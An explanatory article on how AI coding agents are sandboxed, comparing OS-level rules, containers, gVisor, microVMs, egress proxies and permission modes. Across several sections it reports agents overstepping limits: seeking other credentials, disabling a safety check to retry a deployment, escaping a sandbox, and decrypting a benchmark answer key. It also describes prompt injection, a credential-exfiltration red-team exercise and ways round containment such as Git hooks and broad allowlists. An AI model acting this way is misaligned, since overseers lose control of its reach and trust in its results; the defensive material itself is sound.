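# Sandboxing AI agents: how containment works and whether behaviour in a sandbox predicts behaviour in production

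## What does it mean to put an AI agent in a sandbox?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by choosing one action at a time and seeing each result before choosing the next. Coding agents do this on real computers, where they read and edit files, run commands and install software. A sandbox limits which files, networks and other resources a program can reach, whatever the program tries. Putting an agent in a sandbox means running its commands within those limits, so that a bad command can damage only what the sandbox lets it reach. People also use "sandbox" to mean a mock environment in which researchers watch how an agent behaves, and public discussion often confuses the two meanings.

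### One turn of a coding agent

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives the model instructions and tools and turns its text into actions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes between Claude Code, the harness, and Claude, the model inside it.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a project. The harness combines general instructions, a list of available tools, a note on the current folder and the user's request into a text called the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a short structured request to do one thing, such as run the project's tests. The tool call is only text, so nothing has happened on the computer yet. The harness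 then runs the command as an ordinary program, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. In later rounds, the model might return tool calls to search for the relevant file, open it, edit it and run the tests again. The cycle stops when the model returns a message for the user without another tool call.

Bolin calls everything from the request to that final message one turn, and a turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. The message may be only one line long, because the agent's main product is usually the changes it makes on the machine. Most of what can go wrong is also in those changes.

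Every action in this loop passes through the harness and then the operating system, so engineers can contain the agent by setting limits at either point between the model's text and the running command. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) builds on this by comparing the model to an untrusted user of a shared computer, and the software that runs the agent to the kernel, the core of an operating system that controls access to files and devices.

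### Whose permissions the agent has

Operating systems generally give a program the permissions of the account that started it, so when a developer launches an agent from her own account, each command the agent runs has her permissions. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* tells users that Claude can do anything they can do from the command line. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns that Claude Code comes with no file restrictions configured, so a shell command can access protected university data or authentication keys on the user's computer.

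An agent's reach is all the files, systems, accounts and people that its actions can affect. A stored key can extend that reach from one laptop to a company's database, where mistakes are harder to undo. Claude Code copies each file before editing it so that the user can restore the earlier version, but Anthropic notes that actions on databases, deployments and other remote systems can't be reversed this way.

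### Three sources of harm

Some harm comes from honest mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of an agent that assumes a shared resource is set aside for testing. In a case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, even though it could have belonged to someone else.

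Harm can also start with an outsider. Prompt injection is text that someone plants in material the agent will read, such as a web page or a file, and that the agent then treats as instructions. This is possible because the harness adds the output of every tool call to the same prompt that holds the user's request. Pirch and colleagues found this mixing of trusted and untrusted text in all four of the agents they examined, which were general-purpose assistants that people run on their own machines. Harnesses do label the parts of a prompt by source, and some labels carry more weight than others, but how much weight each one gets depends on the model.

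Developers have made injection much harder but have not ruled it out. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that, on one benchmark, the success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 was roughly 0.1% for a single attempt and 5 to 6% after a hundred attempts that adapted to the model's responses. Rates also vary widely between models. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. Without added safeguards, attacks succeeded on average 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's newest models and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison calls for some caution because Anthropic paid for it and competes with OpenAI. Even the lower rate still matters for an agent that reads many web pages.

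The remaining source of harm is a model that understands its task but pursues it in ways nobody wanted. One agent in Anthropic's log hit an authentication error and, without asking, began searching the computer's settings for other credentials. Another saw a deployment fail a safety check and retried it with the check switched off. Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager and finds it hard to catch because it involves no hostile reasoning and looks like ordinary problem-solving taken too far. Its engineers have also seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and identify the benchmark they were taking in order to decrypt its answer key. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

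Anthropic puts misaligned models, meaning those with a goal of their own, in a separate category. It wrote in March 2026 that it did not see this in practice, but that was before the incidents later that year in which agents under test entered real outside systems. An observer who sees only an agent's commands may struggle to tell whether it has an unwanted goal or is pursuing the intended goal by unwanted means.

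A sandbox can contain a harmful command without anyone knowing what caused it. If a credential never enters the sandbox, no command run inside can send it out, whether the command came from a confused model, an attacker or a careless user.

### What a sandbox adds to prompts, instructions and training

Several other controls act on the same loop, and it is easy to mistake them for a sandbox.

A permission prompt lets a person decide whether a command may run. Once approved, the command can reach whatever the account can reach. In *Sandbox*, OpenAI distinguishes Codex's sandbox, which sets technical boundaries, from its approval policy, which determines when the agent must stop and ask. Prompts also depend on human attention, which fades. Claude Code users approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic. In an experiment the company ran with 1,053 paid testers, each tester saw one plainly dangerous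 command among routine requests, and only 13.6% caught it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. An automated reviewer, itself a model, blocked 89% of the same commands, but it still judges one action at a time, and Anthropic does not count it as an isolation boundary.

Written instructions are weaker still. A line that tells the agent to stay inside the project folder is only text for the model to read, and Pirch and colleagues class such guidance as suggestion, which later text can override. In a long session the harness also condenses the conversation to save space, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from the beginning can get lost. Codex has both an instruction and an enclosure, which are easy to confuse because the harness puts a description of the sandbox in the model's prompt. Deleting that description would not weaken the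 enclosure, though the model would presumably attempt more things that fail.

Training a model to behave well can greatly change what it tends to do, as the injection figures show, but it does not limit what the model's commands can do. In February 2026, Anthropic staged an attack on itself, known as a red-team exercise. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included, among routine steps, a request to send stored credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the legitimate user, the model's safeguards had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing network traffic would have stopped the attack.

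A sandbox works without the model's cooperation. Software outside the model checks each attempt to open a file or a connection against fixed rules and blocks any that break them, regardless of the model's reasoning. The same limits apply to any programs that the agent's commands start, such as a package manager.

The guarantee covers only what runs inside the sandbox, though, and users often assume that this includes more than it does. Bolin explains that the Codex sandbox applies to the tool that runs shell commands, but not to third-party tools that users connect. Claude Code's built-in sandbox likewise doesn't cover the agent's file-editing tools. A sandbox also doesn't make permitted actions safe. Anthropic reminds users that an agent with write access to a project can still damage it, and that data the agent can read can leave through any network access it has.

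### Fifty-year-old foundations

The problem of containing untrusted programs is older than AI agents. Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox, described it in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer wants to run someone else's program on confidential data and needs to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson pointed out that a wrong answer leaves evidence, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign.

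Lampson described three ways a program can leak information. It can write to storage that an outsider later reads. It can misuse a legitimate channel, such as by encoding data in the bill it sends for its services. Or it can use a covert channel, which was never meant to carry information, such as by slowing the machine down in a pattern that another program can detect. Isolating the program from all others would confine it, but Lampson thought this impractical, and it would be just as impractical for a coding agent that has to download packages. His workable rule was that if a confined program calls an untrusted program, that program must be confined too. Codex applies the same rule by making the commands an agent starts inherit the agent's limits.

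Lampson also observed that confinement is a constraint someone imposes on a program when it runs, not "an intrinsic property of a program". He wanted to confine arbitrary programs, trustworthy or not. His framing therefore suits agents well, since nobody can list in advance the commands a model will generate.

Two years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) set out eight design principles. The best known is least privilege: every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". An agent that runs with a developer's whole account to fix one test has far more privileges than it needs. Two of the other principles apply directly to sandboxes. Access should be refused unless explicitly permitted, because people soon notice when a request is wrongly refused but may not notice when one is wrongly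 granted. The system should also check every access to every object, and a sandbox that covers only shell commands does not do this. Saltzer and Schroeder offered these principles as warnings, not absolute rules.

### The two meanings of "sandbox"

So far "sandbox" has meant an enclosure that protects real systems. In discussions of AI safety it often means a test environment that researchers build to observe an agent, often with invented data and simulated services. The two meanings are easy to confuse because researchers usually run a test environment inside a protective enclosure, and one piece of software may serve both purposes. But a claim that an agent "behaved safely in a sandbox" could mean either that the agent tried nothing harmful or that it tried and the enclosure stopped it.

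Whether a sandbox holds depends on its software and configuration, and people test these by attacking them. Finding one way out proves that the sandbox fails, but not finding one proves little. Saltzer and Schroeder attributed this difficulty to the requirement being a negative one. To show that a system prevents all unauthorised use, its designers must show that they anticipated every possible threat. Experts who tried to break into a large number of the general-purpose systems of that era succeeded in every case.

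The main question about a test environment is whether the behaviour researchers saw there carries over to production, meaning real use with real users, data and systems. A stronger enclosure does not help answer this, because the問題 is inferring from one set of conditions to another. The same problem arises with people. The 1,053 testers in Anthropic's experiment worked in a set-up built for the study, not on their own projects, and they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what. They might have been more careful with their own employer's database, or less careful with nobody watching. Anthropic is similarly cautious about its automated reviewer. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked it with synthetic examples, the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and Anthropic warned readers not to take 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

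An agent's behaviour in a sandbox may also differ from its behaviour in production because the model recognises that it is in a test. The harness, the software around the model, may differ too. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Externalization in LLM Agents* that many of the largest gains in agents' reliability have come from changing this software rather than the model. A result for a model in one harness is therefore only partial evidence about the same model in another.

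An enclosure can fully contain an agent during a test that gives a misleading picture of how the agent will behave in production. It can also protect a company from an agent whose behaviour nobody has studied. If the enclosure around a test environment leaks, the agent's actions during the test can affect real systems.

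## How does a sandbox limit what an agent can do?

Every limit in a sandbox ultimately depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system. An ordinary program can reach the disk, the network or another program's memory only through a system call, which is a request to the kernel to do something such as open a file or connect to an address. The kernel checks whether the program has permission before carrying out the request. A sandbox either gives the kernel stricter rules for one program or puts another layer between the program and the kernel.

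Suppose a developer asks an agent to add charts to a web project. The agent chooses a charting package and runs the package manager, which downloads the package from a public registry and runs its install script. The script starts with the same access as the agent's command. In this example, it tries to read the private key that the developer uses to log in to company servers and send it to a machine that the script's author controls. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* lists such malicious packages among the threats that a sandbox should limit. The theft needs two permissions, one to read the key file and one to connect to the author's machine.

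### Operating-system rules on one process

The lightest sandboxes run the agent's command on the developer's own machine. The kernel applies extra rules to the running program, called a process, and to every process it starts. On macOS, the sandbox uses a built-in framework called Seatbelt to set these rules. The sandbox gives the kernel a profile of permitted files and connections, and the kernel blocks everything else.

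Linux offers several separate tools:

- bubblewrap starts a process inside namespaces, which are private views of the system. The process sees only the folders that bubblewrap puts in its view, and it may see no network at all.
- Landlock lets a process give up access to all but a list of folders and network ports, for itself and its descendants. It needs no administrator rights.
- seccomp filters system calls by type, so the kernel can refuse whole classes of request that a build or a test never needs.

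The install script inherits these limits through the package manager, so if the rules deny access to the key file, the script gets an error when it tries to open it. But someone has to write that rule. By default, Claude Code's sandbox, which uses Seatbelt and bubblewrap, lets commands read most of the computer's files, including credential files.

This method barely slows programs down, but it breaks some tools. Anthropic lists Docker, the container software, and watchman, which monitors files for changes, as incompatible with its sandbox. Most database drivers can't connect from inside, even to a permitted host, because they don't support the sandbox's one network channel. The usual fix is to run such a tool outside the sandbox, where it has the user's full access. A sandboxed process also shares a kernel with everything else on the machine, so a flaw in that kernel could let a hostile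 program escape.

### Sandlock

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines Landlock and seccomp into a sandbox for agents that needs no administrator rights. The kernel alone enforces rules that are fixed before a command starts, such as which folders it may read. Other decisions depend on what the program does while running, such as which address it tries to contact. For these, the kernel pauses the system call and passes it to a supervisor, a small program outside the sandbox. The supervisor can refuse the request, allow it or carry it out itself, using its own copy of the address so that the program can't swap in another one after the check. Sandlock refuses any request that neither the kernel nor the supervisor can safely resolve.

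The supervisor can also tighten the rules during a run. Installing a package requires access to the registry, but the tests that follow may not need the network, so the supervisor can block network access for the rest of the run once it detects the test program starting. Because hostile code can use any name, Wang and Zheng treat a program's name only as a cue to tighten the kernel rules, which provide the protection.

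On a six-core workstation, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a trivial command, while Docker took roughly 44 times as long as Sandlock to run it. Wang and Zheng also tested Redis, a database server that handles many small requests. Redis completed about 75,200 write requests per second inside Sandlock and 75,500 outside, a difference within measurement noise, but reached only about 76% of its unsandboxed speed in Docker. When Sandlock's supervisor had to handle every network message, a round trip rose from 20 to 55 microseconds, but this hardly matters to an agent whose model calls take between 0.1 and 10 seconds.

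Python, Node and two common build and test tools ran unmodified in Sandlock once they had access to their temporary folders. Sandlock needs a recent Linux kernel, version 6.12 or later. Its limits worked as intended in all ten checks that Wang and Zheng ran. Wang and Zheng built Sandlock and chose simple cases of permitted and forbidden actions, so the checks confirm that the rules work but are little evidence of how Sandlock would withstand an attack. They leave kernel flaws out of scope and recommend a virtual machine where hostile users share a computer.

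### Containers

A container packages a program with its own files and libraries and starts it in a full set of namespaces, so the program has its own file system, process list and network. The install script would look for the key in the container's home folder instead of the developer's. The key would be there only if someone had mounted the folder that holds it, which means making that folder on the host visible inside the container.

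According to Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, a container's strength depends on its setup. The document's sample configuration removes special kernel privileges, runs the agent as an ordinary user, cuts off the network, mounts the code read-only and gives the agent a small scratch area that disappears when the container stops. A single overly permissive setting can undo these protections. For example, Docker creates containers through a background service, and an agent that can send commands to that service effectively controls the host.

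Even a carefully configured container shares the host's kernel. Docker's default filter blocks about 44 types of system call, and the rest reach that kernel. Containers also take a few hundred milliseconds to start. That delay is negligible for a service that runs for weeks, but it adds up for an agent that may run dozens of short commands a minute, each in a new container.

### User-space kernels

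gVisor adds a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program, in what engineers call user space. It intercepts the container's system calls and answers most of them itself. A hostile script would have to break gVisor first, and even then would have only limited access to the real kernel.

The slowdown depends on the work. According to Anthropic, pure computation runs at about full speed, simple system calls take about twice as long, and work that constantly opens and closes files can be 10 to 200 times slower. Installing packages involves many small files, so the charting example is probably near the slow end.

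gVisor also has to imitate Linux closely enough for software to run on it. Wang and Zheng mention problems with build tools that rely on subtle details of system calls. Whole agents do work, however. Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, run three different agents in separate gVisor sandboxes, along with the models behind them and the chat server they share. Anthropic uses gVisor containers for the code that Claude runs in its claude.ai chat product.

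gVisor makes escape harder without changing what the container may do. If the developer has mounted her home folder, the install script can read the key inside gVisor just as it could in a plain container.

### MicroVMs

A virtual machine runs a complete operating system with its own kernel. Processor features isolate it from the host, and a program called a hypervisor, or virtual machine monitor, supplies its virtual disk and other devices. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the virtual machine's kernel would still have to break the hypervisor to reach the host.

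A microVM keeps this separation but drops most of the virtual devices, so it starts faster and gives attackers fewer targets. Firecracker, which several agent sandboxes use, can boot a microVM in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 megabytes of extra memory. Anthropic cautions that virtual machines are not automatically safer than gVisor, since much depends on the quality of the monitor and the device code.

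| Mechanism | What applies the limit | What an escaping program would have to break | Approximate start-up time |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Rules on one process | The host's kernel | The host's kernel | 6 ms (Sandlock), 30 ms (bubblewrap) |
| Container | The host's kernel | The host's kernel | 300 ms (Docker) |
| gVisor | A substitute kernel running as a program | gVisor, then the host's kernel | 200 ms |
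| MicroVM | The processor and the virtual machine monitor | The monitor or its device code | 100 ms (Firecracker) |

The start-up times are round figures from Wang and Zheng. They timed only Sandlock and Docker in their benchmark, so the other figures are a rough guide.

Strong isolation can also make an agent harder to monitor. When Anthropic put its Cowork product in a virtual machine, corporate security teams could no longer use their monitoring software to see what the agent was doing. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as watching live.

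### SideKernel and its two boundaries

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) presents a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Macs. The paper calls the boundary between the sandbox and the host the south boundary, and the boundary between the sandbox and all other machines the north boundary. The south boundary protects the developer's computer, including every file she hasn't shared with the sandbox. The north boundary keeps shared data from leaving and protects other machines from attacks by the agent. In the package example, the script would have to cross the south boundary to read the key and the north boundary to send it away.

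When SideKernel starts, it creates a disposable microVM and mounts the current project folder, where the agent can read and change everything. The agent needs the user's approval to access any other file on the Mac. Network control is much coarser, because a single switch blocks all outside traffic except the connection to Anthropic's model.

That switch doesn't suit a package installation, because the package manager can't reach the registry unless outside traffic is allowed, and then the install script can connect anywhere. The script still can't reach the developer's key on the Mac, but it could send out the project's files, including any passwords stored in them. Prasakis leaves an allowlist of chosen destinations for future work.

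Prasakis compared his product, SideKernel, with four others using 23 yes-or-no tests of convenience, covering file sharing, networking and setup. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and the three other products passed 12. Prasakis designed the tests for SideKernel, which has had no formal security review, and he didn't measure its speed or overhead.

His informal survey suggests that speed isn't the main complaint about sandboxes. Of 33 current and former users, eight had trouble with networking, eight disliked having to set up their tools again, and seven found file sharing hard or slow. Only four said the sandbox was slow or slowed down their machine. The sample was small and included many security professionals, so this is weak evidence.

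### Reading and writing files

In any type of sandbox, someone has to choose which files the agent can access and what it can do with them. Read-only access lets the agent study code without changing it. Anthropic's Cowork has a mode in which the agent can edit files but not delete them. An overlay stores the agent's changes separately from the original files, so the user can inspect the changes and then keep or discard them.

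Read-only access stops an agent from damaging files, but the agent can still read them, and project folders often contain passwords in settings files. Tracekit Box, an early open-source sandbox, addresses this by never copying files it recognises as credential files into its microVM (Ghosh, 2026).

Write access carries a less obvious risk, because a project can contain files that other programs run automatically. Git hooks, for example, are small scripts that run when a developer saves a version of the code. If the install script changes such a file, the changed file may later run outside the sandbox with the developer's full permissions. Anthropic therefore blocks sandboxed commands from writing to a list of these files, even inside the project folder. As a result, Git operations sometimes fail when they need to replace a protected file.

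### Egress through a proxy

Cutting off the network entirely would stop the key from leaving, but it would also stop the installation. Most agent sandboxes instead block direct network access and leave one channel to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards traffic only to destinations on an allowlist. In the example, the developer allows the package registry, so the download succeeds, but the proxy refuses the script's connection to its author's machine.

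A sandbox's network proxy often checks little besides the destination. By default, Claude Code's proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it relies on the host name the program gives and can't inspect what the program sends. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox might exploit this to reach a host that isn't on the list of allowed hosts. A proxy that decrypts traffic can check more, but every program in the sandbox then has to trust the proxy's security certificate, which complicates setup.

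Even a perfect check of destinations lets data go to the permitted ones. Anthropic came to see each entry on an allowlist as a grant of capabilities, because the agent can use everything the permitted site offers. A large code-hosting site, for example, supplies packages but also accepts uploads, so if it is allowed, the install script could upload the key there. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* notes that the files an agent reads also go to the company that runs the model, with or without a sandbox.

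Ghosh's Tracekit Box gives its microVM no network card, so every connection goes through a proxy on the host. The host also looks up each site's IP address, because a sandboxed program could otherwise hide data in the lookups. The proxy refuses connections to internal addresses, even if the allowlist permits them. A request to an unlisted site waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it. The system passed all 13 of the project's end-to-end checks, but Ghosh says it does not assess what the agent sends to an approved site.

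### Why file limits and network limits need each other

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that a sandbox needs both network and file limits. Without network limits, a compromised agent could send out sensitive files such as private keys. Without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

If the developer restricts only file access, the install script can't read the key, but it can still send out anything it can read, such as the project's source code, and download additional hostile code from anywhere.

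Now suppose she limits only the network. The script can read the key but can't send it to the script author's machine. It can still write anywhere on the computer, though, so it could change a file that runs the next time she opens a terminal. The added code would run outside the sandbox, with no network limit, and could send the key then.

A file limit's rules on reading therefore protect the key directly, and its rules on writing protect the network limit. With both kinds of limit in place, the script fails at each step. If the developer forgets to deny access to the key, the network limit may still stop the script from sending it out. If the allowlist is too broad, the file limit may still stop the script from reading the key, so a single mistake is less likely to lead to a theft. Anthropic advises users who loosen one limit to check that they haven't undone the other.

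### Keeping credentials outside

File rules can hide a key that the agent doesn't need. But an agent often does need credentials, such as a token (a kind of password for software) to download packages from a company's private registry. The agent can send its requests without the real token, and the proxy can hold the token and add it on the way out.

Some programs won't start without a token, so Tracekit Box gives them a meaningless placeholder. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token only in requests to hosts that the user has linked to that token, and it removes the real token from any reply. Claude Code offers a similar option. The method works only if the proxy can decrypt the traffic. If it can't, Claude Code sends the placeholder unchanged, so the login fails but the real token isn't exposed.

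An install script that steals the placeholder gets nothing of value, but while it is running it can still use the real credential, because the proxy adds the credential to the script's requests just as it does to the agent's. Keeping a credential outside the sandbox prevents theft but not misuse, so the credential's permissions also matter.

Docker's *Isolation layers* explains that, by default, programs inside Docker's sandbox can ask a helper on the host to sign login requests with the developer's private key. The key itself never enters the sandbox, so the install script can't copy it. But for as long as the script runs, it could use the key to log in to a company server if the network rules allow that connection.

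### Limits on processor and memory

A faulty or hostile script can also use up the machine's resources. A Linux kernel feature called control groups can cap the resources that a group of processes uses. Anthropic's sample container gets 2 gigabytes of memory, two processors and at most 100 processes, so a script that keeps starting copies of itself soon hits the limit. If the caps are too tight, large builds will fail.

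Sandlock's supervisor counts new processes and memory requests instead of using control groups. Wang and Zheng consider this adequate for faulty code, but recommend control groups for code that deliberately tries to exhaust the machine's resources. None of these limits would protect the key, since reading and sending a small file takes almost no resources.

### Disposable and reversible state

Many sandboxes are disposable. When a job ends, the system deletes the container or microVM and anything a script left inside. The next job starts slowly because the new sandbox has to load its packages and data again. *Readie* (2026) addresses this with snapshots, saved copies of a sandbox that already have commonly used packages in memory. It reports shorter start-up and total running times in a test on 15,000 scripts.

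Snapshots can also undo an agent's mistakes. Before a risky command, the system records the state of the sandbox, and if something goes wrong it restores that state. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains why the snapshot has to include the memory of running programs as well as the files. If the system restores only the files, a running program may still refer to a package that is no longer on the disk. If it restores only the memory, the program resumes with files that have changed since the snapshot.

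Copying everything at each step is slow. Dong and colleagues found that between steps an agent typically changed about 12% of the programs' memory and 0.005% of the files, so DeltaBox saves only the changes. On a set of code-repair tasks, it saved a state in about 11 milliseconds, while the agent was already waiting for the model, and restored one in about 2 milliseconds. The widely used E2B sandbox took 1,072 milliseconds to save and 425 to restore on the same workload. Restoring a state by copying the files back and repeating all the earlier commands took 14.2 seconds. Speed matters most when an agent tries many solutions and often returns to an earlier state, or when developers train a model on thousands of parallel attempts.

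Other designs let the user review changes before they take effect. Sandlock can collect a command's file changes and then apply or discard them. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a sandbox that groups actions into units that either complete or are fully undone. The sandbox's designers report that every rollback succeeded in their own evaluation.

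Rollback can only undo changes inside the sandbox. If the developer discovers the hostile package an hour later, restoring a snapshot can remove it and repair every file it changed, but can't retrieve a key that has already been sent out. Wang and Zheng suggest holding outgoing requests until someone approves the results, but they have not built this.

### Five layers in one product

Docker Sandboxes combines most of these mechanisms. Each agent runs in its own microVM, and Docker describes five layers of isolation around it. The table applies these layers to the install script, assuming the key is in the developer's home folder and she has shared only the project.

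| Layer | Effect on the install script | If the layer were missing |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Hypervisor | The script finds no key, because the microVM doesn't contain the home folder | The script runs on the host and can read the key |
| Network | A proxy on the host refuses the connection to the author's machine | The script can send out anything it finds in the microVM |
| Docker Engine | The script can start containers only inside the microVM | The script could use the host's container service to reach the key |
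| Workspace, in clone mode | The script changes a private copy of the project | The script's changes appear in the real project at once |
| Credential proxy | The script finds no keys for the model's service | The script can read the keys that the agent uses |

Agents often need to build and run containers, which lighter sandboxes can't support. Docker therefore runs a separate Docker Engine inside each microVM and gives the agent no path to the one on the host.

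The workspace layer depends most on which mode the developer chooses. In clone mode, the agent works on its own copy of the project, and the developer decides which changes to bring back. The agent can still read the original project, including password files that the developer has told Git to ignore. With a direct mount, the agent edits the real project, and Docker states that no boundary separates those edits from the host.

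While the other four layers hold, the install script can't find the key or contact its author. The direct mount leaves it one option, which is to alter a Git hook in the shared project. That change doesn't appear in Git's normal list of differences, and the hook runs on the developer's own machine the next time she saves a version of her code. Docker advises reviewing files from a sandbox as carefully as a contribution from a stranger.

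## Which limits do coding agents have in everyday use?

Coding agents' default limits differ widely. The sandbox is on by default in OpenAI's Codex but off in Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. All three also use approval prompts, and in 2026 several makers began using a second model to handle approvals. Defaults change often, and those described below are from late 2026.

### Default sandboxes

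For Claude Code and Gemini CLI on the user's own computer, the table describes the sandbox after the user has switched it on.

| Agent | Sandbox on by default? | Commands can read | Commands can write to | Network |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Codex, on the user's computer | Yes | Files in general, unless the user denies some | The project and temporary folders | Off |
| Claude Code, on the user's computer | No | Almost the whole computer | The project and a temporary folder | Each new site needs approval |
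| Gemini CLI, on a Mac | No | Most files | The project | Open |
| Codex cloud | Yes | Its own container | Its own container | Off once setup is finished |
| Claude Code on the web | Yes | Its own cloud sandbox | Its own cloud sandbox | Allowlisted sites |

Codex has the strictest defaults of the three local agents. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands can edit the project but not its Git records or Codex's own configuration, and anything that needs the network or another folder requires approval. Users can loosen these limits by adding folders, letting chosen commands run outside the sandbox, or turning on the network, which is then unrestricted unless they also turn on a destination filter. OpenAI advises against using the option nicknamed "yolo", which removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts.

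In Claude Code, the user has to type a command to start the sandbox, and on Windows it works only inside a Linux subsystem. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless the user has set it to exit. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may ask to run it again outside. The user decides whether to allow this in the mode that requires approval for most actions, but the retry runs without approval in the mode that skips permission checks. A strict setting turns these retries off, and companies can impose it on all their developers.

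According to Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*, users can turn on the sandbox with a flag, an environment variable or a settings file. The default Mac profile restricts writing to files but leaves reading and the network open, so it would not stop a hostile install script from reading a private key and sending it out. Stricter profiles also limit reading or route traffic through a proxy, and users can choose a container or gVisor instead. If a command needs more access, Gemini CLI lists the folders or network access required, and the user's approval covers only that run.

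Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, also has a sandbox, according to Cornelißen's *Agenten-Sandbox* (2026). *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, explains that many commands run without further review because the sandbox or an allowlist already covers them. A second model reviews actions that must be judged in context. New users get this review by default, and existing users can enable it in the settings. Cursor also has an auto-run option that approves every action, according to Docker's *YOLO Mode*.

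Coding agents that run in their maker's cloud have no direct access to the user's computer. During setup, Codex cloud can use the network to install packages and can read any secrets the user has configured. It removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline unless the user enables internet access. Claude Code on the web can reach only approved sites by default, according to the unofficial guide Claude Almanac, and users can choose no access or full access instead.

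### Permission modes and command rules

Permission modes determine which actions wait for approval. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six for Claude Code:

- Manual mode lets the agent read files but asks before most other actions.
- A mode for accepting edits also lets it change project files and run common file commands.
- Plan mode lets it explore the project, but it can't edit anything until the user approves a plan.
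- Auto mode replaces most prompts with review by a second model.
- A mode for automated jobs refuses anything the user hasn't approved in advance.
- Bypass mode runs nearly everything immediately.

Anthropic says that Claude Code now starts ordinary terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan. A new session therefore has an automatic reviewer but no sandbox. A new Codex session has a sandbox, and the user decides whether to approve requests to leave it. Codex users can choose automatic review instead, but in OpenAI's desktop app they must first enable it in the settings.

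Users can also write rules for particular commands. In Claude Code, an allow rule lets a command run without a prompt, an ask rule forces a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the command even in bypass mode. Codex has similar rules for commands that run outside its sandbox.

These rules depend on recognising the text of a command. For example, Claude Code normally asks before deleting the user's home folder, even in bypass mode. Anthropic warns that this check can miss some commands and does not replace a sandbox.

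Broad permission rules can remove most of the protection. A rule that allows every command starting with "python" lets the agent run almost any program it writes, even though it covers only one tool.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to prompts after approving many. The 97% approval rate among Claude Code users is only weak evidence of it, because most requests are probably harmless and a user who read each one carefully would also approve nearly all of them. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests, which OpenAI takes as a sign that the reviewer doesn't obstruct ordinary work.

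Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. That shows they don't approve everything by habit. But people may reject a plan because they want a different design, so the gap doesn't measure how carefully they look for danger.

The experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence, because the researchers knew which command was dangerous. The testers caught few of the dangerous commands, and auto mode let through only six of the ones they caught. So requiring both to approve each command would have stopped less than one percentage point more of the dangerous commands than auto mode alone. People working on their own projects would have to do far better than the testers to match auto mode.

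Programmers who review code carefully may still be inattentive to permission prompts. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) describes a survey of 203 users of coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. These answers are self-reported and don't show how often harm followed. Reviewing the finished code can't replace reviewing actions, because the code doesn't show which commands the agent ran or what it sent over the network.

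A sandbox can make most permission prompts unnecessary. When Anthropic introduced Claude Code's sandbox, it reported that sandboxing had cut these prompts by 84% in internal use. That figure doesn't show how much harm the sandbox prevented, or whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

How much a sandbox reduces approval prompts depends on the work and on where the boundary lies. In an illustrative snapshot of Codex use at OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each still have interrupted someone in manual approval mode. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) used these figures in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* to explain why OpenAI added a second model.

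### How Claude Code's auto mode works

In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the user's rules, then allows most read-only actions and ordinary edits inside the project. A separate model, called a classifier, checks most other actions and allows or blocks each one before it runs. The default classifier is usually Claude Sonnet 5.

The classifier compares the proposed action with what the user asked for. Anthropic gives it the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's earlier tool calls, except simple reads and searches. Anthropic leaves out the results of those calls so that hostile text in a web page or file can't influence the classifier directly. A separate check scans incoming results for suspicious instructions before the agent reads them.

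By default, the classifier blocks actions such as:

- downloading code and running it straight away
- deploying software to production
- deleting cloud storage in bulk
- sending sensitive data to outside services

It lets the agent install packages the project already declares and push code to most branches of the project's own repository, though it still checks what the push contains.

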